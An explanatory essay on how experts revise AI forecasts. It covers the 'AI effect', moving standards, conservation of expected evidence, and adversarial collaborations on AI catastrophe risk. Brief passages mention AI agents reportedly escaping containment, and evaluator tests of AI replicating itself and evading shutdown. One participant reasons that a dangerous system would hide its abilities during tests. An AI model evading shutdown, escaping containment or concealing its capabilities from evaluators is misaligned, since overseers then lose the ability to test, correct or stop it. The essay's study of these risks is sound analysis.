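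A third group said their forecast would have held if not for an outside shock, such as a leader's sudden death. People who doubted that AI could settle a famous conjecture can similarly point to Alpöge's guidance in the Riemann proof.

Finally, some experts said they had made the right mistake, for example because overestimating the Soviet threat was safer than underestimating it. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, wrote in 2025 that releasing it immediately would probably have been fine, but that this didn't make it responsible given what people knew at the time. He may well be right about the decision, but the forecast of misuse still needs correcting.

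Any of these defences can be true. The Soviet coup, for example, could have succeeded. Tetlock was suspicious because experts used them unevenly. Those whose forecasts had come true seldom said they had almost been wrong.

### The AI effect

People who expected a machine to fail can also decide that the task never required intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked about this in the 1970s, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed the joke in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "Tesler's Theorem": "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Pamela McCorduck described the habit the same year in *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field. She wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, a chorus of critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Later writers call this the AI effect and often credit her with the term.

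The list of such tasks has grown since then. Wright (2026), in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*, recalls that people once considered chess too complex for any machine. After Deep Blue and then AlphaGo, which beat one of the best Go players, people still thought computers would never write poetry.

But changing one's mind about the task is often correct. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that a game requires broad intelligence, and gives a new machine a 5% chance of having it. She treats the two questions as independent. A machine with broad intelligence has a 90% chance of winning. A machine without it can't win if the game requires broad intelligence, and has a 50% chance if the game doesn't.

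| Possibility | Credence before | Chance of a win | Credence after a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game requires broad intelligence, machine has it | 4.5% | 90% | 44% |
| Game requires it, machine lacks it | 85.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Game doesn't require it, machine has it | 0.5% | 90% | 5% |
| Game doesn't require it, machine lacks it | 9.5% | 50% | 51% |

After a win, her credence that the machine has broad intelligence should rise from 5% to 49%, and her credence that the game doesn't require it should rise from 10% to 56%. Someone who changes only the second belief has ignored half of the evidence. She might then find that the machine can do nothing except play this game. She thinks this is only 1% likely if the machine has broad intelligence and certain if it doesn't, so the 49% would fall to about 1%, and she could be almost sure that she was wrong to think the game requires broad intelligence.

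That discovery should also affect her opinion of the next task. If her 90% confidence was based on the equivalent of ten earlier cases, and five tasks in a row then turn out not to need broad intelligence, her confidence about the sixth should fall to 60%. That figure may be too low, because the tasks people cite are the ones machines have already managed. But a critic who is just as confident each time that the next task will be the real test has learned nothing from the previous ones.

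### Three checks

Three questions help to tell a justified change of standard from an excuse:

- Did the person state the qualification before the result?
- Would they have counted a failure as evidence for their view?
- Could a machine meet the new standard, and could people tell if it did?

A qualification recorded before the result can't be a product of hindsight bias. The question about failure comes from conservation of expected evidence. If the machine had lost, the woman's credence in its broad intelligence would have fallen from 5% to about 0.6%, so she can't treat a win as irrelevant. The last question matters because people can't lose an argument if no result would meet their standard.

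These are signs of a good explanation, but a correct explanation can lack some of them. For example, if a model saw the answers in training, its score is unreliable even if nobody warned of this beforehand.

### Hofstadter on chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter also asked whether a chess program would ever beat every human player. He guessed that programs might, but that "they will not be exclusively chess players". He thought they would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

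Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in February 1996, but lost the match and didn't win one against him until 1997. Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, just as a plane can fly without flapping its wings.

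He added this qualification only afterwards, and in 1979 he had said roughly the opposite. It was still the right conclusion, because Deep Blue could only play chess. He also said openly that he had changed his mind, rather than claiming, as in the worst cases of the AI effect, that everyone had always known chess was mere calculation.

Hofstadter kept testing machines on language, and in a 2022 article for *The Economist* he described asking GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt for the second time. The model gave a date, and he called such answers "cluelessly clueless". About a year later, after better models had come out, he said in an interview that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought machines could match people in principle, but not soon enough to worry about.

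Machines could therefore meet his remaining standard, and he still accepted it when they seemed close to doing so. The speed of his reversal suggests that at least one of the two judgements was too confident. A model's answers to trick questions in 2022 were weak evidence about what later models would do. The fluency of those later models was also weaker evidence of human-level intelligence than his alarm implied.

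### The Turing test

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. In the game, a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

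In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had questioners talk to both a person and a machine, then pick the human. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, questioners picked it over the real person 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Critics replied that the test measures how easily people are fooled.

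That reply dates back to at least 1980, when the philosopher John Searle argued that a program could produce perfect answers by following rules and still understand nothing. When a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in 2014, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that this mainly showed how easily people can be deceived. A result from 2025 also supports the critics. GPT-4.5 passed as human only 36% of the time when it wasn't told to play a character. Its knowledge and reasoning were the same with or without that instruction, so its success depended heavily on its manner.

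Searle would not have counted a failed Turing test as evidence for his argument, so he can consistently ignore a pass. But no conversation could meet his standard for understanding, so his argument can't be used to forecast what machines will be able to do, and it is very little help to someone who wants to know whether AI will take over a call centre.

The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor did risk being wrong when he bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2002 that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Their rules include two-hour interviews with each of several judges, so GPT-4.5's five-minute conversations don't satisfy them. Kapor agreed to the longer test in advance, whereas a critic who first asked for it in 2025 would seem evasive. AI Forecast Ledger lists Kurzweil's side as on track.

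The result is harder to dismiss for anyone who used to cite stilted chatbots as proof of how limited AI was. To be consistent, they have to count good conversation as some evidence of machine intelligence, even if it is weaker evidence than Turing hoped.

### Chollet and the ARC tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, but GPT-4o solved about 5% of them in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% within the organisers' cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing.

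Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He added that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), that passing ARC had never been meant as proof of AGI, and that a harder second version was coming. He had good evidence that these caveats weren't an excuse, since his 2019 paper had listed weaknesses of the test and work on the second version had started in 2022. But the organisers had added "AGI" to the test's name in 2024, so understandably, people expected a pass to mean more.

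Before o3, Chollet had cited the low scores as a sign that larger language models would not lead to general intelligence. o3's high score therefore counted against that view, unless o3 was something other than a language model. Chollet suggested that it was something else, because it seemed to search through many possible solutions before answering. But an OpenAI researcher described it as a language model with more reinforcement learning. If that is right, Chollet kept more of his earlier view than he should have.

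Machines could meet his new standards. The released version of o3 scored about 3% on the second test, which came out in March 2025, but GPT-6 Astra, with its adapter, later scored close to the maximum on the third.

Chollet also gave a more lasting criterion in his post about o3. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that this had not happened by November 2026. The criterion is clear, and a machine could meet it. But AI could transform most office work and still fail to meet it because of a single type of puzzle that remained easy for people and hard for AI.

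### Marcus and the mathematicians

A summary of *Moonshots EP 183* (2025), an interview with Eric Schmidt released in July, describes what he called the "San Francisco consensus", the view that AI would produce world-class mathematicians and programmers within one or two years. Todd reports that Marcus called a mathematical forecast Schmidt made that same month "pure fantasy".

Sixteen months later, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave several reasons not to generalise from it. Marcus thought current AI could not have done it without Alpöge. The proof also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which has more than two million lines, took people many years to write, and has no equivalent in medicine or business. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory and said he had predicted in 2024 that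 checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

Marcus had made points like the one about Lean before he lost the argument. *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) argued for systems that combine neural networks with explicit logic, shortly after two such systems from Google DeepMind had done well on olympiad problems. But this record makes it harder to defend his dismissal of a forecast about mathematicians as "pure fantasy". If he expected checkable methods to help most in mathematics, he had less reason than other sceptics to dismiss it.

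In the same 2024 essay, Marcus wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out". Two years later, Anthropic alone was earning about $65 billion a year. Marcus still argues that AI companies aren't profitable enough to justify the investment in them, which is a different claim and could be true.

His explanation of the Riemann proof fits the Navier–Stokes proof less well, since OpenAI's agents found that proof before putting it into Lean. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, wrote that the system behind OpenAI's October results might be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean in a field where computers can check answers. He complained that OpenAI had revealed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. The complaint is fair, since 377 successes mean much less if the system failed at 100,000 other problems, but it doesn't show which of his two possibilities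 is more likely.

Marcus does better than most critics at setting standards that a machine might meet. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe a wager about AGI that Marcus had offered to Elon Musk, with tests fixed in advance. Other experts raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk never answered. One of the five tests was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Marcus included the same task in a list of ten challenges he drew up with Brundage at the end of 2024.

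On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved approximately none of the ten. Six days later, OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version. This isn't a clean pass, because the proof and the Lean version don't correspond and one proof is far fewer than "arbitrary proofs". But it is close enough to show that Marcus ran a real risk of being wrong about the challenge. He had just used the score of zero as an argument against Musk's forecasts, so he will have to count any challenge that AI does meet as an argument for them.

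### Other explanations of the proofs

Schneier and Rafi (2026) wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* on 28 August that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", though they granted that the models were producing stunning results at the level of PhD researchers. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof eleven days later. The proof refutes their claim if "capable" means able to settle hard questions, but they may still be right if it includes choosing the questions and building theories.

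In October, Frank (2026) called the results "without a doubt an achievement, full stop" in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, then stressed that people had given the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. This is true, but a doctoral student usually gets a problem and a reading list from a supervisor, and nobody thinks less of the student's proof. Frank's point is a good reason to doubt that AI can set its own research agenda, but it gives little reason to doubt that the machines did the mathematics.

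A stronger objection is that the Riemann proof doesn't do what a proof is for. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight, which rules out millions of lines of Lean code. The idea behind this definition is much older than the machine's proof, although redefining proof just after a machine has found one looks like the AI effect. In April 2026, months before the autumn's results, *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) argued that AI could destroy mathematics while barely touching it. It opened with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

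A machine could also meet this standard by writing a proof that mathematicians learn from. But the standard can't justify a failed forecast about a different question. Someone who said in 2024 that AI would not settle the Riemann hypothesis for decades was wrong, even if nobody learns anything from the code.

### Hinton on radiologists

Optimists do the same. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger cites an American count in which the number of radiologists grew by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Researchers expect the supply to grow by another 25.7% by 2055 and the shortage to continue.

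Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His original remark was not limited to images, and if hospitals had stopped hiring radiologists by 2021, he would surely have counted that as a success.

Hinton had treated reading scans as the whole job, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for decisions. He had underestimated what radiology required, the opposite of Hofstadter's mistake about chess, but both men learned something about the task they had misjudged. The number of radiologists alone doesn't show whether software now reads scans better than people, which was the more technical half of Hinton's claim.

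### Dated promises by company leaders

Musk said in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". In August 2026 he said AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus calls this the same prediction with the date quietly moved from 2025 to 2027. The later prediction is narrower because it leaves out physical work, but Musk didn't present it as a correction. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and got no reply.

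Schmidt was right to expect rapid progress in mathematics but wrong about programmers' jobs. According to SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*, he said in April 2025 that AI was about to take over most programming jobs, but Todd found no large effect on employment by October 2026. Anyone who remembers only one of these forecasts will trust Schmidt too much or too little.

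AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026. It counted the olympiad gold medal forecast as correct and the other four as wrong. Those four were the forecasts by Hinton, Amodei and Musk, and one by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its results are not a fair estimate of how often optimists are right. It also has to interpret the predictions. Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce, which is hard to prove wrong. Two AI models check the site's verdicts.

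The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions is even less useful for judging optimists as a group, because it lists only forecasts that failed or are still open. A similar list could be made of sceptics' failed forecasts. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the claims of Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and by 30% in the first half of 2026.

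### How the AI Futures Project graded its scenario

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and included many specific numbers so that people could check them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the pace of actual events with the scenario's. A pace of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

They put the overall pace at about 65%. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75%. The result depends on the averaging method. When they gave each category of prediction equal weight, the pace came out between 58% and 66%, and they used this less flattering method for their headline figure. The average of the individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%.

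| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid 2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |

One grade also depends on which forecast it is measured against. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that METR's 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's published graph, which contained an error. Readers saw the graph in April 2025, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the publication. The 1.04 figure is better evidence of whether the group understood the trend.

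A pace of 65% also implies that only the timing was off, but it gives specific dates that could prove wrong. At that pace, the scenario's leap from automated programming to superintelligence, which it placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid 2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the two expected it between mid 2028 and mid 2030.

The method still assumes that the world is on the scenario's path and differs only in speed, so it can't easily reveal that the path is wrong. By mid-2025, for example, the SWE-bench score had gained 2.5 of the 13 points that the scenario predicted, while revenue was ahead of schedule. Averaging the two hides the possibility that AI was earning money for reasons unrelated to the abilities the authors had in mind. But they listed the individual results, as Steinhardt had when he scored his own forecasts, so readers can look for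 such patterns.

### Whether people can know in advance what a task requires

Asking for qualifications beforehand may be unfair, because people often learn what a concept requires only by seeing cases. Nobody in 1979 could have listed every way to play excellent chess without general intelligence, because nobody had seen one. The philosopher Imre Lakatos showed in *Proofs and Refutations* that mathematicians work like this too. When someone found a solid that contradicted a theorem about polyhedra, mathematicians sometimes realised they had never properly defined a polyhedron. Some new definitions merely excluded the counterexample, while others led to better theorems.

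Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that in March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 no AI would be able to write, on its own, a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal in the field. Litt would pay $750 if he lost and receive $250 if he won, so if he was betting to make money, he thought AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding.

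Litt conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced new results on several long-standing problems. He had assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which turned out to be false. The models lacked many skills that human mathematicians use, but were so far ahead in others that they could do without the missing ones. Litt learned this by watching the models work, so he could hardly have said it beforehand.

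Yet Litt also said that he had been "wrong about the timelines", and he conceded the bet more than three years early, when no journal of that rank had accepted such a paper. He revised his idea of what mathematics requires but still accepted the loss, which answers much of the objection. An explanation that comes only after the result can be sound. It changes what we should infer from the result about other tasks, but the original forecast was still wrong. The explanation also has to apply to the next case. Litt learned that an *Annals* paper doesn't need every human skill, so he should be less sure that anything else in mathematics does.

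### People who said they were wrong

Todd called his 7% forecast for a Millennium Prize-type problem "woefully off". When he argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, many readers accused him of believing company hype, but he now thinks he underestimated the pace. Because he named the mistakes behind his numbers, others can check whether his later forecasts repeat them.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson revised his views the most. He recalls that twenty years ago, he and his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) says that these things have now happened, that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes, and that he himself was wrong. He attacks the "neverending shell game" in which people deny that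 AI will do something, then say that nobody ever denied it, and then name a new feat that will really change their minds. He thinks his past self, shown the news of September 2026, would have agreed that it looked like the start of a technological singularity, and he holds himself to that judgement.

By November, Aaronson was more careful than most. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he describes a dinner at which someone assumed that AI would need several more years to prove the hypothesis. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and woke the next morning to news of the proof.

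People who admit an error can still update too much or too little. In September, Aaronson wrote that there was no longer any real uncertainty that the rest of people's lives would mostly revolve around AI. That claim goes well beyond what proofs and escaped agents can establish. "Time to panic" isn't a probability, so readers can't use it to work out how large his update should have been. His test also depends on his memory of what he and his colleagues would have accepted in 2006, and he quotes nothing they wrote at the time.

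## Saying in advance what would change a forecast

Aaronson judged his change of mind by what he remembered thinking in 2006. He would have had a firmer test if he had written down at the time which events would change his mind and by how much. Several groups of forecasters have since done this for AI.

One way to set out what would change a forecast is an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, show that they can state each other's views fairly, and agree beforehand on what evidence would change each side's mind. These projects don't often end in agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

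### A collaboration on AI risk

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, in either case for at least a million years. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the 2022 tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

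In April 2023, the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. The participants argued online for eight weeks and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the median forecasts had moved only to 0.12% and 20%.

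The participants' main task was to find events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each event, participants gave its probability and the credence they would have in catastrophe if the event happened. The organisers then used conservation of expected evidence to work out the credence each person should have if the event didn't happen.

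| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: catastrophe with / without it | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: catastrophe with / without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
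| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not average to the group's overall forecast.

Each group expected to learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is just deference. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, there is probably new evidence that would convince you too. The answers to six other questions would not have changed the forecast of the median person in either group at all. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests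 of AI systems before release.

### What a question is worth

A question is worth little to a forecaster if neither answer would change her mind, or if she is already almost sure of the answer. The "value of information" combines the two. Let p be her present credence and q her credence once she knows the answer. The distance between them is

D(q) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and the value of the question is

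P(event) × D(credence if it happens) + P(no event) × D(credence if it doesn't)

D is zero if the answer doesn't change her forecast, and it grows as q moves away from p. If q is right, D is the improvement she should expect in her log score (the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened) from moving from p to q.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will move to 28%, and if it doesn't, to 15.7%. The distances from 20%, measured by KL divergence, are 0.0184 and 0.0061, so the question is worth 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0061, or about 0.0104. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.500. The question is worth about 2% of that, which was enough to rank among the better questions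 for the concerned group.

An alarming event can have almost no value by this measure. If AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the sceptics gave these disasters only a 0.25% chance, so the question was worth about 0.01% of the maximum to them. Such events are still worth watching for, and the organisers call them "red flags". For half of the concerned group, each person's best question was worth at least 5% of the maximum, and for half of the sceptics it was worth at least 9.5%.

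### How much of the gap the best question would close

The question most likely to bring the two sides closer to agreement was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

The organisers illustrate its effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, would hardly move either way. Yael, at 22.9%, would rise to 30.5% after such a finding and fall to 19.4% without one. Their disagreement, currently 22.7 points, would widen to about 30 with the finding and narrow to about 19 without it.

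Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. Using a compromise probability of 22%, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that answering the question should close 5.35% of the gap, which they convert to 1.2 points. But that percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement. A plain weighted average of the two gaps shrinks by only about one point.

Even that point depends on their disagreement about how likely the finding is. By Yael's own probabilities, Yael's average future credence is still 22.9%, as the theorem requires. It drops to 21.9% only when the average uses the compromise probability of the finding, which is lower than Yael's. If two people agree on how likely an event is, and each person's probabilities are consistent, learning whether it happened can't be expected to shrink the gap between them in percentage points.

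The dispute was also mostly about later decades. Both groups were about 90% sure that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. For a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Events before 2030 provide little evidence about a disagreement like that. The sceptics' low credences also limited how far they were likely to move, since someone who starts at 0.1% can have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

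### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find more valuable questions by interviewing experts. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events, with numbers showing how much each one would change the probability of the outcome. In their illustration, learning that a person is vaccinated halves the chance she is infected, and then learning she was exposed multiplies it by 3.5.

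Researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100. The interviews led to 75 questions, on which eight superforecasters gave conditional forecasts. The most informative question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. Its value of information averaged 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

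The factor of nine is rough, because it comes from eight people who mostly thought the risk was low. It also compares a selected group of the interview questions with questions that had become popular for other reasons. Still, the comparison shows that the AI questions people most like to forecast aren't necessarily the ones that would change their minds about the danger. Anyone can now record conditional forecasts in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which pairs the extinction question with four of the most valuable events.

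### Whether people moved as they had said

One of the events in the collaboration seems to have happened. The mathematics question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI would count as responsible if people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI system. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both appear to meet this condition, although the rules leave the decision to a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

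Most participants had thought such a proof unlikely, but they had also said it would barely change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% with a proof and 0.10% without one. The concerned group's medians were 20% with a proof and 24% without, so a proof would, if anything, have reassured them slightly. Someone can expect advanced AI sooner because of the proofs and keep the same estimate of the danger without contradicting themselves. But a participant who now cites the proofs as a reason for much greater alarm has to explain what they overlooked in 2023.

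The 2023 forecasts don't show whether the participants kept to their plans. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this for their own forecasters once questions begin to resolve in 2030. Some early evidence from the collaboration is discouraging. The concerned participants had often expected new AI policies to change their estimates very little. In quick forecasts, their median estimate was 20% if the United States adopted at least four of twelve proposed policies and 23% if it didn't. Yet during the same two months, three of them lowered their estimates because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously, and one of the three went from 60% to 30%. If attention lowers the risk by making good laws more likely, the laws should lower it at least as much.

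### One person's list

A person working alone can make a similar plan. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, an October 2023 post inspired by Carlsmith's essay, covers seven topics. For most of them, it gives an expectation, what would violate it and roughly how much to update if that happened.

| Expectation | What would violate it | Planned update |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopt responsible scaling policies (safety rules tied to a model's capabilities) by the end of 2024 (70%) | At least one doesn't | Medium, towards more worry |
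| Google's Gemini model scores within 10 percentage points of GPT-4 across many benchmarks | Gemini is substantially better | Slight, towards advanced AI arriving sooner |
| Between 3 and 10 significant advances in alignment research in 2024 | More than 10, or fewer than 3 | Substantial if more, moderate if fewer |

Readers can look up whether the companies adopted such policies and how Gemini scored. They can also check whether each update goes in the direction the author stated, but not whether it is the stated size, because the author never gives a probability of catastrophe or says how many percentage points a "medium" update is. Only the author can judge what counts as a significant advance in alignment, although he or she gives two examples from 2023.

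The list also includes events that should not matter. The author thought it 65% likely that people would notice significant AI interference in the 2024 American election, but planned to ignore it unless it affected policy or research. AI could clearly already be used for this, so whether anyone did it would reveal little about the technology. Someone who writes this down beforehand is less likely to treat a frightening news story as evidence about something else.

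By conservation of expected evidence, if a failure to adopt safety policies would raise the author's worry by seven points, and the chance of adoption is 70%, then adoption should lower it by three points. The post mentions only the rise. Its author also expects to become "a bit more worried about misuse threats", which is consistent only if some less likely development would reduce that worry by more. The post does suggest one, a strong ban on open-source models.

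### Checking a plan before the event

One sceptic in the collaboration found a mistake of this kind without help. The sceptic had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.000001%, then guessed on a call that there was a 50% chance of changing that figure within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic wrote, "Maybe that means my forecast is too low", and raised it tenfold.

The organisers also checked for inconsistent answers and dropped only 13 of 647 sets. But they had asked for just three numbers and calculated the fourth, so the check caught only sets in which the fourth was impossible or exactly 0 or 100%. People who have to supply all four numbers themselves can make many more mistakes.

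Suppose a chemist gives a 40% chance to the hypothesis H that, within five years, AI systems will propose most of the compounds that drug companies test. Next spring, a laboratory will test ten compounds designed by AI, and the system will pass if at least two work. She thinks a pass is 60% likely if H is true and 20% likely if H is false. She writes that a pass would raise her forecast for H to 60%, and that a failure would leave it at 40% because it is still early.

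Her overall chance of a pass is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 36%, so her two planned credences average 0.36 × 60% + 0.64 × 40%, or about 47%, when they should average her present 40%. She plans to count a pass in favour of H without counting a failure against it. She can't fix this by raising her present credence to 47%, because her pass probabilities would then imply 73% after a pass and 31% after a failure.

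Bayes' rule moves her original 40% to 67% after a pass and 25% after a failure. The 25% seems too low to her, and she realises this is because laboratory tests often go wrong for reasons unrelated to the compounds. She puts the chance of this at one in four, which reduces both of her pass probabilities by a quarter.

| | First draft | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in H now | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of a pass if H is true | 60% | 45% |
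| Chance of a pass if H is false | 20% | 15% |
| Overall chance of a pass | 36% | 27% |
| Credence after a pass | 60% | 67% |
| Credence after a failure | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average of the two | 47% | 40% |

She was partly right that a failure would mean little, but she had to express that in the pass probabilities. She also has to check that her planned credences fit those probabilities, not only that they average to 40%. With a 27% chance of a pass, planned credences of 50% after a pass and 36% after a failure would also average to about 40%, but they would contradict her view that a pass is three times as likely if H is true as if it is false.

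### What a plan can miss

Even a consistent plan for updating a forecast can be a poor guide to what the forecaster will later think. The concerned group considered the two escalating disasters twice. After about ten minutes' thought, their median probability of catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, below where they had started. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%.

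Part of the trouble is that people imagine different events when they read the same words. Five concerned participants would have become much more worried if evaluators found that AI could replicate itself and evade shutdown. But one participant, called Ume, would have lowered their forecast from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that a dangerous system with these abilities would probably hide them in a test, so one that revealed them was probably on our side. A sceptic pointed out that the abilities might exist only in a very weak form.

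If evaluators report such a finding, these participants could accept the result and still argue about which kind of event it was. The rules let the evaluators decide what counts as "effective", so participants could dispute even a yes-or-no answer. Forecasters can reduce these disputes by describing a few borderline cases in advance, such as a model that escapes once from a poorly secured computer, and saying how much each would change their forecasts.

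The decisive evidence may also be something that nobody listed. The organisers never asked how people would update if several events happened together, although one advance in AI could cause many of them at once. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree often divide the world into different categories, so a shared list of questions may leave out what matters most to one of them.

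The 2023 list made the same point about unforeseen circumstances, and raised the concern that writing a plan might make it harder to change course properly later. An example soon appeared in the comments. The list covered how to respond to elections, safety policies and benchmark scores, but not to a good argument from a reader. One reader pointed to a paper arguing that lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle to biological attacks, and the author became much less certain that language models make such attacks more dangerous.
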